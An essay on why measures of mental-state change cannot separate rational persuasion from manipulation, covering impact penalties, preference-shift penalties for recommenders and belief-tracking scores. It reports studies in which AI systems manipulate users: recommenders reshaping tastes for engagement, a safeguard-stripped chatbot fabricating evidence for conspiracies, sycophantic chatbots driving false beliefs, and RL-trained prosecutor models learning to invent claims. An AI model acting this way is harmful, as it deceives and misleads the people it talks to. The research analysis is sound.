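# Why measures of mental change cannot tell rational persuasion from manipulation

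## Four ways to change a mind, and how influence is measured

People constantly change one another's beliefs and preferences by teaching, arguing, advertising, flattering and frightening. Some ways of doing this, such as persuasion, are usually considered acceptable, while others, such as manipulation, are considered objectionable, and philosophers have tried to explain the difference. Recommender systems (the software that chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees) and chatbots also change what people believe and want, and researchers who want to train these systems not to manipulate need a score to train them with. Several proposed scores compare a person's *mental state* after the influence with their mental state before it, or with the one they would otherwise have had. Here, "mental state" means the person's beliefs, preferences, emotions and dispositions at a given moment,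 as far as a particular model describes them. A good teacher and a skilled manipulator can leave someone in the same mental state, so a score of this kind may not be able to tell them apart.

### One belief, four afternoons

Take a patient with a serious but slow-moving disease who has to decide about an operation. Of every 100 people who have it, 10 die and 90 survive. In the morning she gives the claim "this operation is right for me" a probability of 0.30. By evening she gives it 0.80. Any of four afternoons could have produced the change:

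1. **The lesson.** Someone teaches her to read survival data and leaves her with the tables. She works out for herself that the operation is worth its risk.
2. **The argument.** Her doctor explains why he recommends the operation, gives her the evidence honestly, and answers her questions.
3. **The frame.** Her doctor tells her that 90% of patients survive. He could have told her that 10% die.
4. **The scare.** Her doctor dwells on how people die of the untreated disease until she pictures it happening to her next week. He knows her fear is out of proportion to the danger.

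The lesson and the argument are both *rational persuasion*, which means changing someone's mind by offering evidence and reasons for them to assess. The lesson is an unusual case because nobody in it argues for anything, but in both cases the patient's mind changes through their own assessment of the evidence.

The frame is a *nudge*, a change in how someone presents a choice that predictably shifts decisions without removing options or noticeably changing their costs. The usual example is a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level. Wording can shift medical choices too. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery, which kills some people immediately, and radiation, which does not but leaves fewer alive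 after five years. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living rather than the chance of dying. Overall, 75% chose surgery with the first wording and 58% with the second.

It is less clear than textbooks suggest how much of this is bias. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and got a much bigger gap, 81.3% against 20.0%. The mortality version gave running totals for surgery: 10 dead during treatment, 32 by one year, 66 by five years. The students' comments showed that several had added the three numbers, got 108 deaths among 100 patients, and judged surgery on that basis. When Macchi and Zulato rewrote the figures as 10 deaths, then 22 more, then 34 more, the framing effect disappeared. This adding error cannot explain framing effects from a single figure such as "90% survive",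 but the result does suggest that part of a well-known effect came from a confusing table. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* makes a more basic objection, rejecting the assumption that a rational person must treat logically equivalent statements alike. If that is right, a patient who responds better to the hopeful wording may not be making a mistake, because perhaps she takes the doctor's choice of words as a hint about what he thinks.

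Defenders of nudging add that the doctor has to phrase the number one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) has a good reply. Some unintended influence is inevitable, but that does not justify deliberate influence. A man on a packed subway train is bound to bump into people, which doesn't make it acceptable for him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

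The scare is the easiest to condemn. The same encyclopedia entry includes something close to it in a list of ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation. The tactic is to find something the person fears about the option you want them to drop, and heighten that fear. But an appeal to emotion is not enough to make influence manipulative. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, which offer their audience no new information and still do not seem clearly manipulative. The scare looks bad because the doctor knows the fear is out of proportion to the risk and heightens it anyway.

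The four afternoons leave out two related concepts, coercion and deception. *Coercion* limits a person's acceptable choices to one, as when the doctor threatens to stop treating her unless she signs. If she signs while her belief stays at 0.30, a measure of belief change would be zero even though the doctor has clearly wronged her. *Deception* means trying to give someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. It can use only true statements, as when a person who wants a friend to miss a flight recites real plane crashes. Carroll, Chan and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation. The doctor's scare is deception if he means her to believe that death is close and thinks it is not. If he only deepens her dread, it may not be.

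*Manipulation* is, provisionally, influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people commonly think objectionable. The last condition is vague, but dropping it would be worse. Manipulation would then include every influence other than argument and threat, and anyone who also thought manipulation always wrong would have to condemn ordinary charm. Philosophers disagree about what should replace the vague condition (the main candidates are bypassing reason, trickery and pressure), and some doubt that any definition will work. By the provisional definition, the lesson and the argument are clearly not manipulation, the scare very probably is, and people who have thought hard about the frame disagree.

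### Penalties for side effects

The idea of scoring an AI system by how much it changes things began with objects. In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") learns to act in ways that maximize a numerical reward. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Breaking the vase doesn't lower the reward, so the robot learns to walk through it. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but there will always be other objects that the penalty doesn't cover.

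An *impact measure* is an attempt to cover what the designer forgot. It is a number for how much the agent changes its surroundings, and the designer usually subtracts it from the reward. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

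Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state. The designer compares $s_{t+1}$ with a *baseline* state, $s'_{t+1}$. The function $d$ gives the distance between the two, and the weight $\beta$ sets how large the penalty for that distance is.

Suppose the short path, which breaks the vase, has a reward of 10, and the path around the vase has a reward of 9. If a broken vase counts as a distance of 1 and $\beta$ is 5, the short path scores 10 − 5 = 5, so the robot goes around. Now suppose a robot cook gets a reward of 20 for an omelette, and the broken eggs also count as a distance of 1. The omelette scores 20 − 5 = 15 and leaving the eggs alone scores 0, so the robot cooks. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a flat prohibition because of this flexibility. A rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would save the vase,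 but it would also forbid the omelette, however large the reward.

If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. An agent with a starting-state baseline takes the dish off the belt, because eating the dish is an irreversible change and the agent loses reward for such changes. The researchers therefore also consider an inaction baseline, which is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. The customer eats the dish in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

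The choice of distance measure is a separate decision, and it can also go wrong. One natural measure, how hard it is to return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

### From vases to minds

A user's tastes can get broken in much the same way as the vase. Recommender systems typically earn reward for engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, regardless of whether the user's preferences change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still perform well by this standard, provided the person kept engaging. A system that plans far ahead can even earn more reward this way, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. They took their question directly from the work on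 side effects, asking how a designer can prevent bad preference shifts when the reward doesn't account for them.

Their answer has the same form as the vase penalty. They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, which assigns a value to every item the system might show. They then measure how much more the items she actually picked are worth under her current preferences than under the preferences she would have had if they had developed in some "safe" way. One safe baseline is the preferences she started with. The other is what they call natural preference shifts, which they approximate by letting the user interact with a recommender that picks items at random.

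Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49 when they valued users' choices by the preferences users had at the time, but −0.08 when they valued the same choices by users' original preferences. The recommender was satisfying tastes that it had largely produced. Training with the penalties lowered engagement to 5.28 and raised the score by original preferences to 6.21. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which shifting preferences would increase engagement, so these results are evidence that the penalties can work, but only weak evidence about how real recommenders behave.

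Carroll, Chan and colleagues similarly present their work on manipulation as an attempt to characterise harmful side effects on people's mental states. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that influencing people towards a chosen result is already easy, and that companies do it to increase engagement and purchases. It is harder to keep a system from influencing people in unwanted ways while it does something else.

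Minds are unlike vases in one important respect: people often want someone to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises for a student. Its whole purpose is to alter what the student believes, and a penalty strong enough to stop it from doing so would make it useless. A more recent proposal starts from this fact. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat preference change as normal and put a ceiling on how much of it a system may cause. Write $\theta_t$ for the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ for the way the system behaves, and $\pi_0$ for the behaviour they use as a baseline. The system's influence at time $t$ is

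$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

which is the distance between the preferences one would expect the person to have under the system and those one would expect under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran allow a system only if this distance stays below one limit at every step and its sum over time stays below another. For education they suggest a human tutor as the baseline, so that a teaching system would pay only for departing from what a tutor would have brought about. They combine the ceiling with other requirements, among them that the system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.

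### States and processes

Kanwal and Tran's ceiling is a *state-based measure*, which means it scores influence using only mental states, compared either before and after the influence or with and without it. The measure that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use is almost state-based. It also uses the items a user picked, but only to weight the gap between two sets of preferences, and it does not record how those items influenced her.

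If the model tracks only the patient's belief about the operation, the lesson, the argument, the frame and the scare all score 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 against the starting state. They also score 0.50 against the inaction baseline if her belief would have stayed at 0.30 without the conversation. Suppose an AI system in the doctor's place receives a reward of 1 when she comes to favor the operation, minus $\beta$ times the score. Its net reward is then $1 - 0.5\beta$ for all four approaches. This is positive when $\beta$ is below 2 and negative when $\beta$ is above 2, in which case the system learns to say nothing. No value of $\beta$ discourages the scare without also discouraging the argument.

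A more detailed model of the patient might help a little, because it could include the skill she gains from the lesson and the dread she feels after the scare. But these are side effects of how the doctor changed her mind. If the dread fades overnight and the 0.80 remains, most of the difference between the two cases is gone by morning, although this doesn't change what the doctor did. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change, permissible preference change and outright preference manipulation. The distance between two mental states measures the size of a change, but not whether it was permissible or manipulative.

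A *process-based measure* is a score that also depends on how the change came about. It could give different scores to two patients who both end at 0.80 because one of them would have stayed at 0.30 if her doctor had said "10% die" instead of "90% survive". This test detects the frame, but it does not detect a scare that would have worked in any wording. Testing whether the doctor believed in the impression he was creating detects the scare but probably misses the frame, since a doctor who says "90% survive" may be sincere. It is not clear that a good measure should separate the lesson from the argument. What would a measure have to include about the message, the patient's reasoning or the doctor's aims to distinguish between these four afternoons where it should?

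## Why a measure of mental states scores the four cases alike

Whatever a measure needs in order to separate the four afternoons, a cleverer way of comparing the patient's morning with her evening cannot supply it. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The measure is state-based, so its score depends only on two mental states, the baseline and the one after the influence.
2. Some rational persuasion and some manipulation share both of these states.
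3. People judge that persuasion and that manipulation differently.

It follows that the score cannot track the judgement. Call the rational persuasion $a$ and the manipulation $b$. Write $s$ for the baseline and $s'$ for the state after, and let $f$ be whatever formula turns two states into a score. Then

$$\text{score}(a) = f(s_a, s'_a), \qquad \text{score}(b) = f(s_b, s'_b)$$

$$s_a = s_b \ \text{ and } \ s'_a = s'_b, \ \text{ so } \ \text{score}(a) = \text{score}(b)$$

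Any rule based only on the score therefore gives $a$ and $b$ the same verdict, but people judge them differently. The proof holds for any $f$, whether a subtraction or an enormous neural network. It also holds for any baseline, although the choice of baseline matters for other reasons.

People almost certainly judge rational persuasion and manipulation differently, since the usual definitions depend on how an influence works, not on which belief the hearer ends up with. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes the two by process, as do the experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) adds that an acceptable process can still lead to a bad outcome, for instance when the hearer lacks important information.

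The distance between two mental states doesn't provide a standard of truth or harm. Even someone who cares only about results needs such a standard, though they could reject the premise and hold that the argument and the scare are equally good if they leave the patient equally well off.

### The same numbers four times

Subtraction gave all four afternoons a score of 0.50, but perhaps subtraction is too crude. A common alternative is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For the patient's new belief relative to her old one it is

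$$0.80\,\ln\frac{0.80}{0.30} + 0.20\,\ln\frac{0.20}{0.70} \approx 0.785 - 0.251 \approx 0.53$$

nats (the nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms).

A result in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) gives a respectable reason to prefer this number. Frankel and Kamenica asked which functions of an old and a new belief can measure the amount of information in a piece of news. They call a measure valid if, for some decision, it equals the value of the news to the person deciding. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions: it is never negative, it is zero for news that changes no belief, and on average its total doesn't depend on the order in which someone reads several pieces of news.

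Plain distance fails the condition about order. Suppose a woman gives a claim a probability of 0.50 and has two reports to read. One is a hint that will move her to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal chance, and the other gives the answer. If she reads the answer first, she moves by 0.50 and the hint adds nothing. If she reads the hint first, she moves by 0.25. The answer then moves her by another 0.25 three times in four and by 0.75 one time in four, so the average total is 0.625. With squared distances, the average total is 0.25 in either order. Frankel and Kamenica show that squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are both valid, and that no true distance function is.

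The better formula is still a function of two beliefs, so all four cases score 0.53. Frankel and Kamenica also interpret their measures as the information in news that moves a *Bayesian*, an idealised reasoner who revises probabilities exactly as far as the evidence warrants. Suppose the patient will have the operation if her belief is above 0.50. By their formula for choices between two options, the news that took her from 0.30 to 0.80 was worth 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, on a scale where 1 is the difference between having the operation when it is right for her and having it when it isn't. This calculation assumes that the evidence warrants her new belief, so it gives the scare 0.30 as well, even though the doctor moved her mostly by frightening her.

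The size of the change isn't suspicious either. Her odds rose from 3 to 7 (about 0.43) to 4 to 1, a factor of about 9.3. By Bayes' rule, evidence justifies this change if it is 9.3 times as likely to turn up when the operation is right for her as when it is not. A positive test result would justify it if the test came out positive for 93% of the patients whom the operation suits and 10% of the others. The survival tables might be evidence that strong for someone of her age and condition. A second wording of the same survival rate is equally likely in both cases, so it justifies no change unless she learns something from the doctor's choice of words. Nobody can tell from 0.30 and 0.80 whether she received strong evidence or a rewording. To find out, someone has to look at what the doctor told her, as a 2017 proposal to discount conveyed information would require.

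### How alike real shifts are

Real persuasion can look much like the example. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model. They told the model to argue for or against the theory and, in most of the studies, allowed it to invent evidence. Their first study had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference in size that could easily be chance. By the researchers' automated fact-check, 26.5% of the claims for the theories were plainly false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against them.

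The two influences did not produce quite the same end state, since belief rose in one group and fell in the other. The model that argued against conspiracies also told some lies. But a penalty on the size of the belief shift would have been nearly the same for both groups, even though one heard falsehoods at more than twice the rate of the other.

A measure that cannot separate every pair of cases could still provide useful evidence of manipulation if large shifts were more common after manipulation than after honest argument. In this study they were less common. Shifts of 40 points or more occurred in 16% of the people whom the model tried to argue out of a theory, and in 7% of those whom it tried to argue into one. A penalty on only very large shifts would have fallen mostly on the debunking.

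### A fuller description of the patient

The most doubtful premise is that the states are ever the same. A probability of 0.80 describes only one part of a person's mental state. The patient's new skill after the lesson and her dread after the scare may be only side effects of how her mind changed. But a measure that also recorded her memory, her understanding and her readiness to revise her beliefs would still be state-based, and it might separate the cases.

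Readiness to revise looks the most promising. Suppose two patients have each moved from a belief of 0.30 to 0.80, and the next morning someone credibly tells them that the figures they heard belong to a different disease. One falls back to 0.30, while the other falls only to 0.75, keeping nine tenths of her change even though the evidence for it is gone. If we describe each patient by her belief and the belief she would have if she lost the evidence, the two were already in different states the evening before the retraction, (0.80, 0.30) and (0.80, 0.75).

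This test does detect a real problem. If fear sustains the belief, taking away the figures won't remove it, and a hearer who no longer responds to the loss of her evidence may well have damaged reasoning. But the test also gives false positives, because the patient who had the lesson may have gone on to find three more studies, in which case she is right to stay at 0.75.

People also keep believing retracted information when nobody meant to mislead them, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment. Participants read that a waterworks shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals. Even after reading that there was no evidence against the company, they still agree that it dumped the chemicals and should take responsibility. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based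 measures* points out that this can happen even when people demonstrably remember the correction. The effect also seems to depend on the subject matter. The evidence is mixed when participants are forming an impression of a person, and *Did he or didn’t he?* suggests this may be because a retracted claim keeps its influence only when it fits with the other things people have heard. A doctor who made an honest mistake about the cause of a symptom could therefore fail the withdrawal test because the mistaken explanation fit so well with what the patient already knew.

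More seriously, the withdrawal test does not detect made-up evidence. After the conversations that promoted conspiracies, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had probably given them false claims, and a second model rebutted those claims one by one. In the first study, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the conversation. In a later study, one participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 during the conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. These people were reasoning well by the withdrawal test, because they gave up the belief when they lost the evidence, but the model had invented much of that evidence. Similarly, a doctor who makes up a survival rate relies on the patient to reason correctly from it, and the patient will reason just as correctly when she learns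 it was made up.

The rebuttals did much more than withdraw evidence, so their effect probably overstates how readily people drop a fabrication. Simple retraction does not eliminate the influence of misinformation, according to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*. Still, the liar passes the test to the extent that people do drop fabrications.

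One-off tricks can also pass the test. The patient who heard "90% survive" may go back to 0.30 when the doctor withdraws the figure, because that withdraws the hopeful wording too. She may have signed the consent form by then.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues propose covertness as one way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, since people are generally aware when someone is trying to persuade them. A designer could add this awareness to the list of mental states, but a person can be mistaken about what is going on. Two patients can both believe that their doctor is giving them a fair summary when only one of them is right, and the difference lies in what their doctors are doing. Participants in Costello and colleagues' first study rated the model that promoted conspiracies as no more biased than the one that argued against them, and they rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger.

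### When there is no damage to find

In some cases the hearer reasons perfectly throughout. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models an ideal Bayesian who talks to a chatbot about a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, the chatbot draws two relevant facts and reports one of them, and she updates her belief. A fact is favourable with probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false. If she assumes the chatbot picks at random, each report multiplies or divides her odds that the claim is true by 1.5. Twelve more unfavourable reports than favourable ones then take her from 50% to 99% confidence that the claim is false.

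A neutral chatbot gives the user an unfavourable fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot never reports anything false, but it reports facts that agree with her when it can. When she voices doubt, it can give her an unfavourable fact if at least one of the two facts available to it is unfavourable, which has probability 1 − 0.6² = 64%. She treats that fact as a random draw, so she doubts a little more and becomes more likely to voice doubt in the next round.

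Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of 100 rounds. A chatbot that always agreed with the user, and could invent facts to do so, drove half of the simulated users to 99% confidence in the falsehood. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this rarer but did not eliminate it, and warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic did not eliminate it either.

In this model, two different influences can produce exactly the same mental state. The trusting user's whole mind, including how she would respond to any later evidence, depends only on her starting beliefs and the reports she has received. By luck, a neutral chatbot could send the same string of true reports that a sycophantic one selected. Two users with the same starting beliefs who received that string would share every belief and disposition, so no description of their minds, however detailed, could distinguish them.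 The two cases would differ only in how the chatbot chose what to report, since even the transcripts would be identical.

Chandra and colleagues' chatbot isn't trying to convince anyone of anything in particular, so one might hesitate to call it a manipulator. But a lobbyist who chose the same facts in order to mislead would leave the listener in the same mental state.

### Writing the history into the state

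Another defense of state-based measures, which works in a sense, is to include in the state a complete record of what happened: every message, what the doctor knew and wanted, and each step of the patient's reasoning. Two different afternoons then never end in the same state, so rational persuasion and manipulation never share their states. Let $h$ be the record, $\tilde{s} = (s, h)$ the enlarged state, and $g(h)$ any process-based measure. A function of two enlarged states can ignore $s$ and return $g(h)$, so every process-based measure becomes a state-based one.

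The argument therefore depends on how the mental state is described. If some rational persuasion and some manipulation coincide under a given description, no formula that uses only that description will separate them. This is a weaker claim than the slogan that mental states are not enough, but the designer of a measure can check whether it applies. She can list everything her model records about a person, then look for a case of honest persuasion and a case of manipulation that agree on all of it. Such a pair is easy to find if the model records only the belief. If it also records how the person responds when evidence is withdrawn, persuasion with an honest statistic and manipulation with an invented one form such a pair.

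A complete record also probably doesn't belong in a *mental* state. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues give each simulated user an internal state containing whatever is needed to predict her long-term behaviour, including her preferences. That seems a natural limit on what a mental state includes, because it covers everything the past has left in her. If a lecture and a con leave someone disposed to act in exactly the same ways from then on, they leave her in the same internal state. The doctor's private opinion that his patient's fear is exaggerated may never enter her head, and a record of that opinion would be information about him.

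Enlarging the state also doesn't help us tell manipulation from rational persuasion. A designer could add a digit to the description of the patient, 1 if the doctor manipulated her and 0 if he didn't, and a measure that returned this digit would be perfect. But someone would still have to work out whether the doctor had manipulated her in order to set the digit.

### Counting every step

A more modest repair is to record only the person's beliefs, but more often. The patient's belief starts and ends at the same value on all four afternoons, but it may change differently in between. A measure could add up all the movement instead of comparing the endpoints. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) argues for measuring beliefs at every turn of a conversation, because the readings can show whether persuasion builds up early or late and whether it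 settles. These process-level signals, as the paper calls them, are more informative than two endpoints, but a series of beliefs is still a series of mental states. The proof also applies to whole series, provided that some argument and some scare produce the same one. Either could easily take the patient from 0.30 to 0.55 to 0.80.

Adding up the movement also penalises good teaching. Consider three ways of getting to 0.80:

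| What happens | The patient's belief | Sum of steps | Sum of squared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor gives reasons for and against | 0.30 → 0.55 → 0.40 → 0.65 → 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| The survival table suddenly makes sense | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Someone flatters her into it over weeks | fifty steps of 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

The plain sum gives its highest score to the doctor who raises objections to his own advice, because the patient moves back and forth as she considers them. No route can total less than 0.50, so this measure never gives an honest persuader a lower score than the endpoint comparison did. Squaring the steps reduces the doctor's score, but it gives the highest score to the moment of insight and a score near zero to the flatterer.

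Squared steps have some theory behind them. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define a person's movement as the sum of the squared steps in her probability, and her uncertainty at probability $p$ as $p(1-p)$. They prove that a Bayesian's expected movement equals her expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives. The patient starts with an uncertainty of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. If her 0.30 is a reasonable starting point and an ideal teacher takes her all the way to the truth, her movement will average 0.21. The teacher can't lower this average by changing the pace or the examples, so a penalty on total movement partly penalizes learning.

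One could instead penalise only the amount by which movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin use this excess as a statistical test of whether people update rationally. It detects some biases, such as overreaction to new signals, but it is a weak test of any one person. For a belief that starts at 0.30 and ends in certainty, their simplest bound rejects rational updating with 95% confidence only if total movement exceeds 4.2, which is about seventeen jumps as large as the patient's. They have sharper bounds, but they also show that a single series of very small steps can never justify a rejection, so the test cannot catch the patient flatterer. The test also flags people nobody is known to have manipulated. In data from more than three thousand forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20% on average.

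Summing over time can also penalise lasting changes more than temporary ones. The penalty that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose adds up the gap between the user's current preferences and her "safe" ones at every step. Suppose a designer applied a simplified version to the patient's belief, measured once a day, with her starting belief as the safe one. A lesson that keeps her belief at 0.80 for ten days would receive a penalty of 10 × 0.50 = 5. A scare that raises it to 0.80 but wears off after a day, by which time she has signed the form, would receive a penalty of 0.50. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call starting preferences a very crude standard, and warn that a system that blindly optimised for closeness to them would act to keep people's preferences from changing at all.

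## Judging the change by its outcome: baselines, truth, harm and later approval

A penalty on the size of a change applies to good and bad changes alike. The obvious fix is to define a good result, which could mean that the patient ends up where she would have gone on her own, holds a true belief, is better off, or is glad the conversation took place. Testing only results is attractive because a designer with a million users can't read every conversation. Such a test can also do better than a simple distance measure because it uses facts beyond the two mental states being compared, such as whether the operation suits the patient. But it can't distinguish an honest argument from a scare when both produce the same change in her mind and the same consequences.

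### Where she would have been anyway

The crudest baseline is the person's initial state. Carroll, Chan and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues, who work on recommender systems, equate manipulation with any significant change in preference. But people also change without being manipulated. For example, a news feed that keeps its readers informed changes their beliefs every day.

If manipulation is measured by how far a person moves from her starting state, a good mathematics tutor gets a bad score. Suppose a student has a 0.20 chance of solving a certain kind of equation, and a system that chooses her exercises raises it to 0.90. The system has caused a change of 0.70, whereas teaching her nothing would have given it the best possible score, zero. This baseline also misses manipulation that keeps a person's belief from changing. If the patient was about to read the survival tables and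 change her mind, and a relative frightened her out of opening them, her belief stays at 0.30 and the relative scores zero.

One can instead compare the person with how she would have changed without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally compare against how preferences develop in someone who could see and absorb all the content and choose freely. No such person exists, so they used the random recommender. For the student, random exercises might raise her chance from 0.20 to 0.50. Subtracting that gain lowers the tutor's score from 0.70 to 0.40, but the remaining 0.40 is what the tutor added by choosing the exercises well, so the measure still penalises good teaching. Kanwal and Tran's human-tutor baseline would shrink the penalty further, though a system that taught better than a human would still be penalised for the difference.

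Using natural change as the baseline does detect the frightening relative's influence, but it misses a scare that only brings the patient sooner to where she would have ended up anyway. If she would have read the tables that evening and reached 0.80 by herself, and a doctor frightens her to 0.80 that afternoon, the baseline shows no difference by bedtime.

It is also unclear what "without the system" means. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention a random feed, a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender, and no platform at all, each of which would probably produce a somewhat different person. The choice is also political. If users left to themselves would have become more polarised, judging a system against that baseline treats the polarisation as acceptable and penalises a system that prevented it.

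A partial remedy, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute to Farquhar and colleagues, is to apply the baseline only to the *delicate state*. This is the part of the world, such as a person's political views, that is hard to specify a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence. The remedy solves the tutor case, because the designer can leave the student's knowledge of algebra out of the delicate state. It doesn't help with subjects where both good arguments and manipulation are common. Political views belong in the delicate state if anything does, and a system changes them whether it gives someone an excellent argument about taxes or flatters her into a new opinion. Someone also has to decide which parts of a person are delicate, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues see no easy way to decide.

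Even after the designer has settled all this, a model has to estimate what the user would have been like without the system, because nobody can observe that. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues could check such estimates because their users were simulated. They valued users' choices by the preferences those users would have had with random recommendations. By that measure, the recommender trained for long-run engagement actually scored −1.09, but the model they had trained on past behaviour estimated 2.05. The model still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, which matters most for choosing between them, but it made the worse system look much safer than it was. They also accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so their method will sometimes penalise harmless systems. They treat a large departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate, and it can justify little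 more than that.

### Whether she believes something true

Truth seems a firmer standard. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the probability someone gives a claim and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the operation is right for the patient, raising her probability from 0.30 to 0.80 cuts her error from 0.49 to 0.04. If it is wrong for her, the same change raises her error from 0.09 to 0.64.

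In a single case, the doctor's score on this measure depends on the facts about the patient's disease. Scaring her scores +0.45 if she happens to need the operation, while an honest argument scores −0.55 if the best available evidence pointed the wrong way, as good evidence sometimes does.

Over many patients the test does better. Suppose the operation is right for 80% of the patients whom an honest argument brings to 0.80. Their average gain is

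$$0.8 \times 0.45 - 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.25$$

Now suppose another doctor frightens every patient to 0.80, and the operation is right for only the 30% whom it suited to begin with. Their average change is

$$0.3 \times 0.45 - 0.7 \times 0.55 = -0.25$$

Averaged accuracy therefore distinguishes influence that carries information from influence that carries none, which no measure of distance could do. But it requires many similar cases in which the right answer eventually becomes known. It also cannot detect a manipulator who knows the truth. A doctor who reads the tables in private and then frightens only the patients whom the operation probably suits can get the same 0.25 as a colleague who shows patients the tables.

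Costello and colleagues' debunking model similarly moved people towards the truth while telling some lies. A test of the resulting beliefs would give those conversations full credit.

Training could make the problem worse, because a system will use whatever changes the belief. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model. Its reward was the rise in the juror's probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With a stubborn juror who began at 0.10, training raised one model's average shift from 0.49 to 0.86, out of a possible 0.90. Invented claims rose from about one per case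 to more than six.

In these trials, Wei and colleagues found that logical appeals were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, as were misrepresentation and pressure to change that belief. The reward did not distinguish between them. If a designer rewarded only movement towards the correct verdict, the reward would be the same whenever the defendant was guilty, so the prosecutor would have the same reason to invent evidence. The juror was a machine, and people might be easier or harder to fool with invented evidence, but the incentive doesn't depend on who the juror is. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies with a direct penalty on unacceptable ones gave the best compromise between persuasiveness and honesty, and such a penalty requires someone to examine the arguments.

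Checking whether a system's *claims* are true also requires looking at its arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined more than 466,000 checkable claims from 91,000 conversations. The average claim scored 77 out of 100 for accuracy, and 19% scored 50 or less. The most persuasive models and prompts tended to produce the least accurate information. This is a good reason to check claims as well as beliefs, although a speaker can also mislead with true statements, as Chandra and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot did.

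A preference can fail the truth test only if it rests on a mistaken belief. Franklin and colleagues classify preferences among the mental states that concern what the world ought to be like, as opposed to those that describe it. If a recommender gives someone a taste for angry videos, the taste itself is not false. Many political opinions combine preferences with factual beliefs. Whether the government should pay every adult $1,000 a month depends partly on what the payments would do and partly on how much one cares about the people who would gain or lose.

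### Whether she is worse off

Harm can be assessed for changes in preferences as well as beliefs, and unlike accuracy it has a formal definition that depends on more than outcome statistics. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are identical, but doctors prefer the first treatment because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

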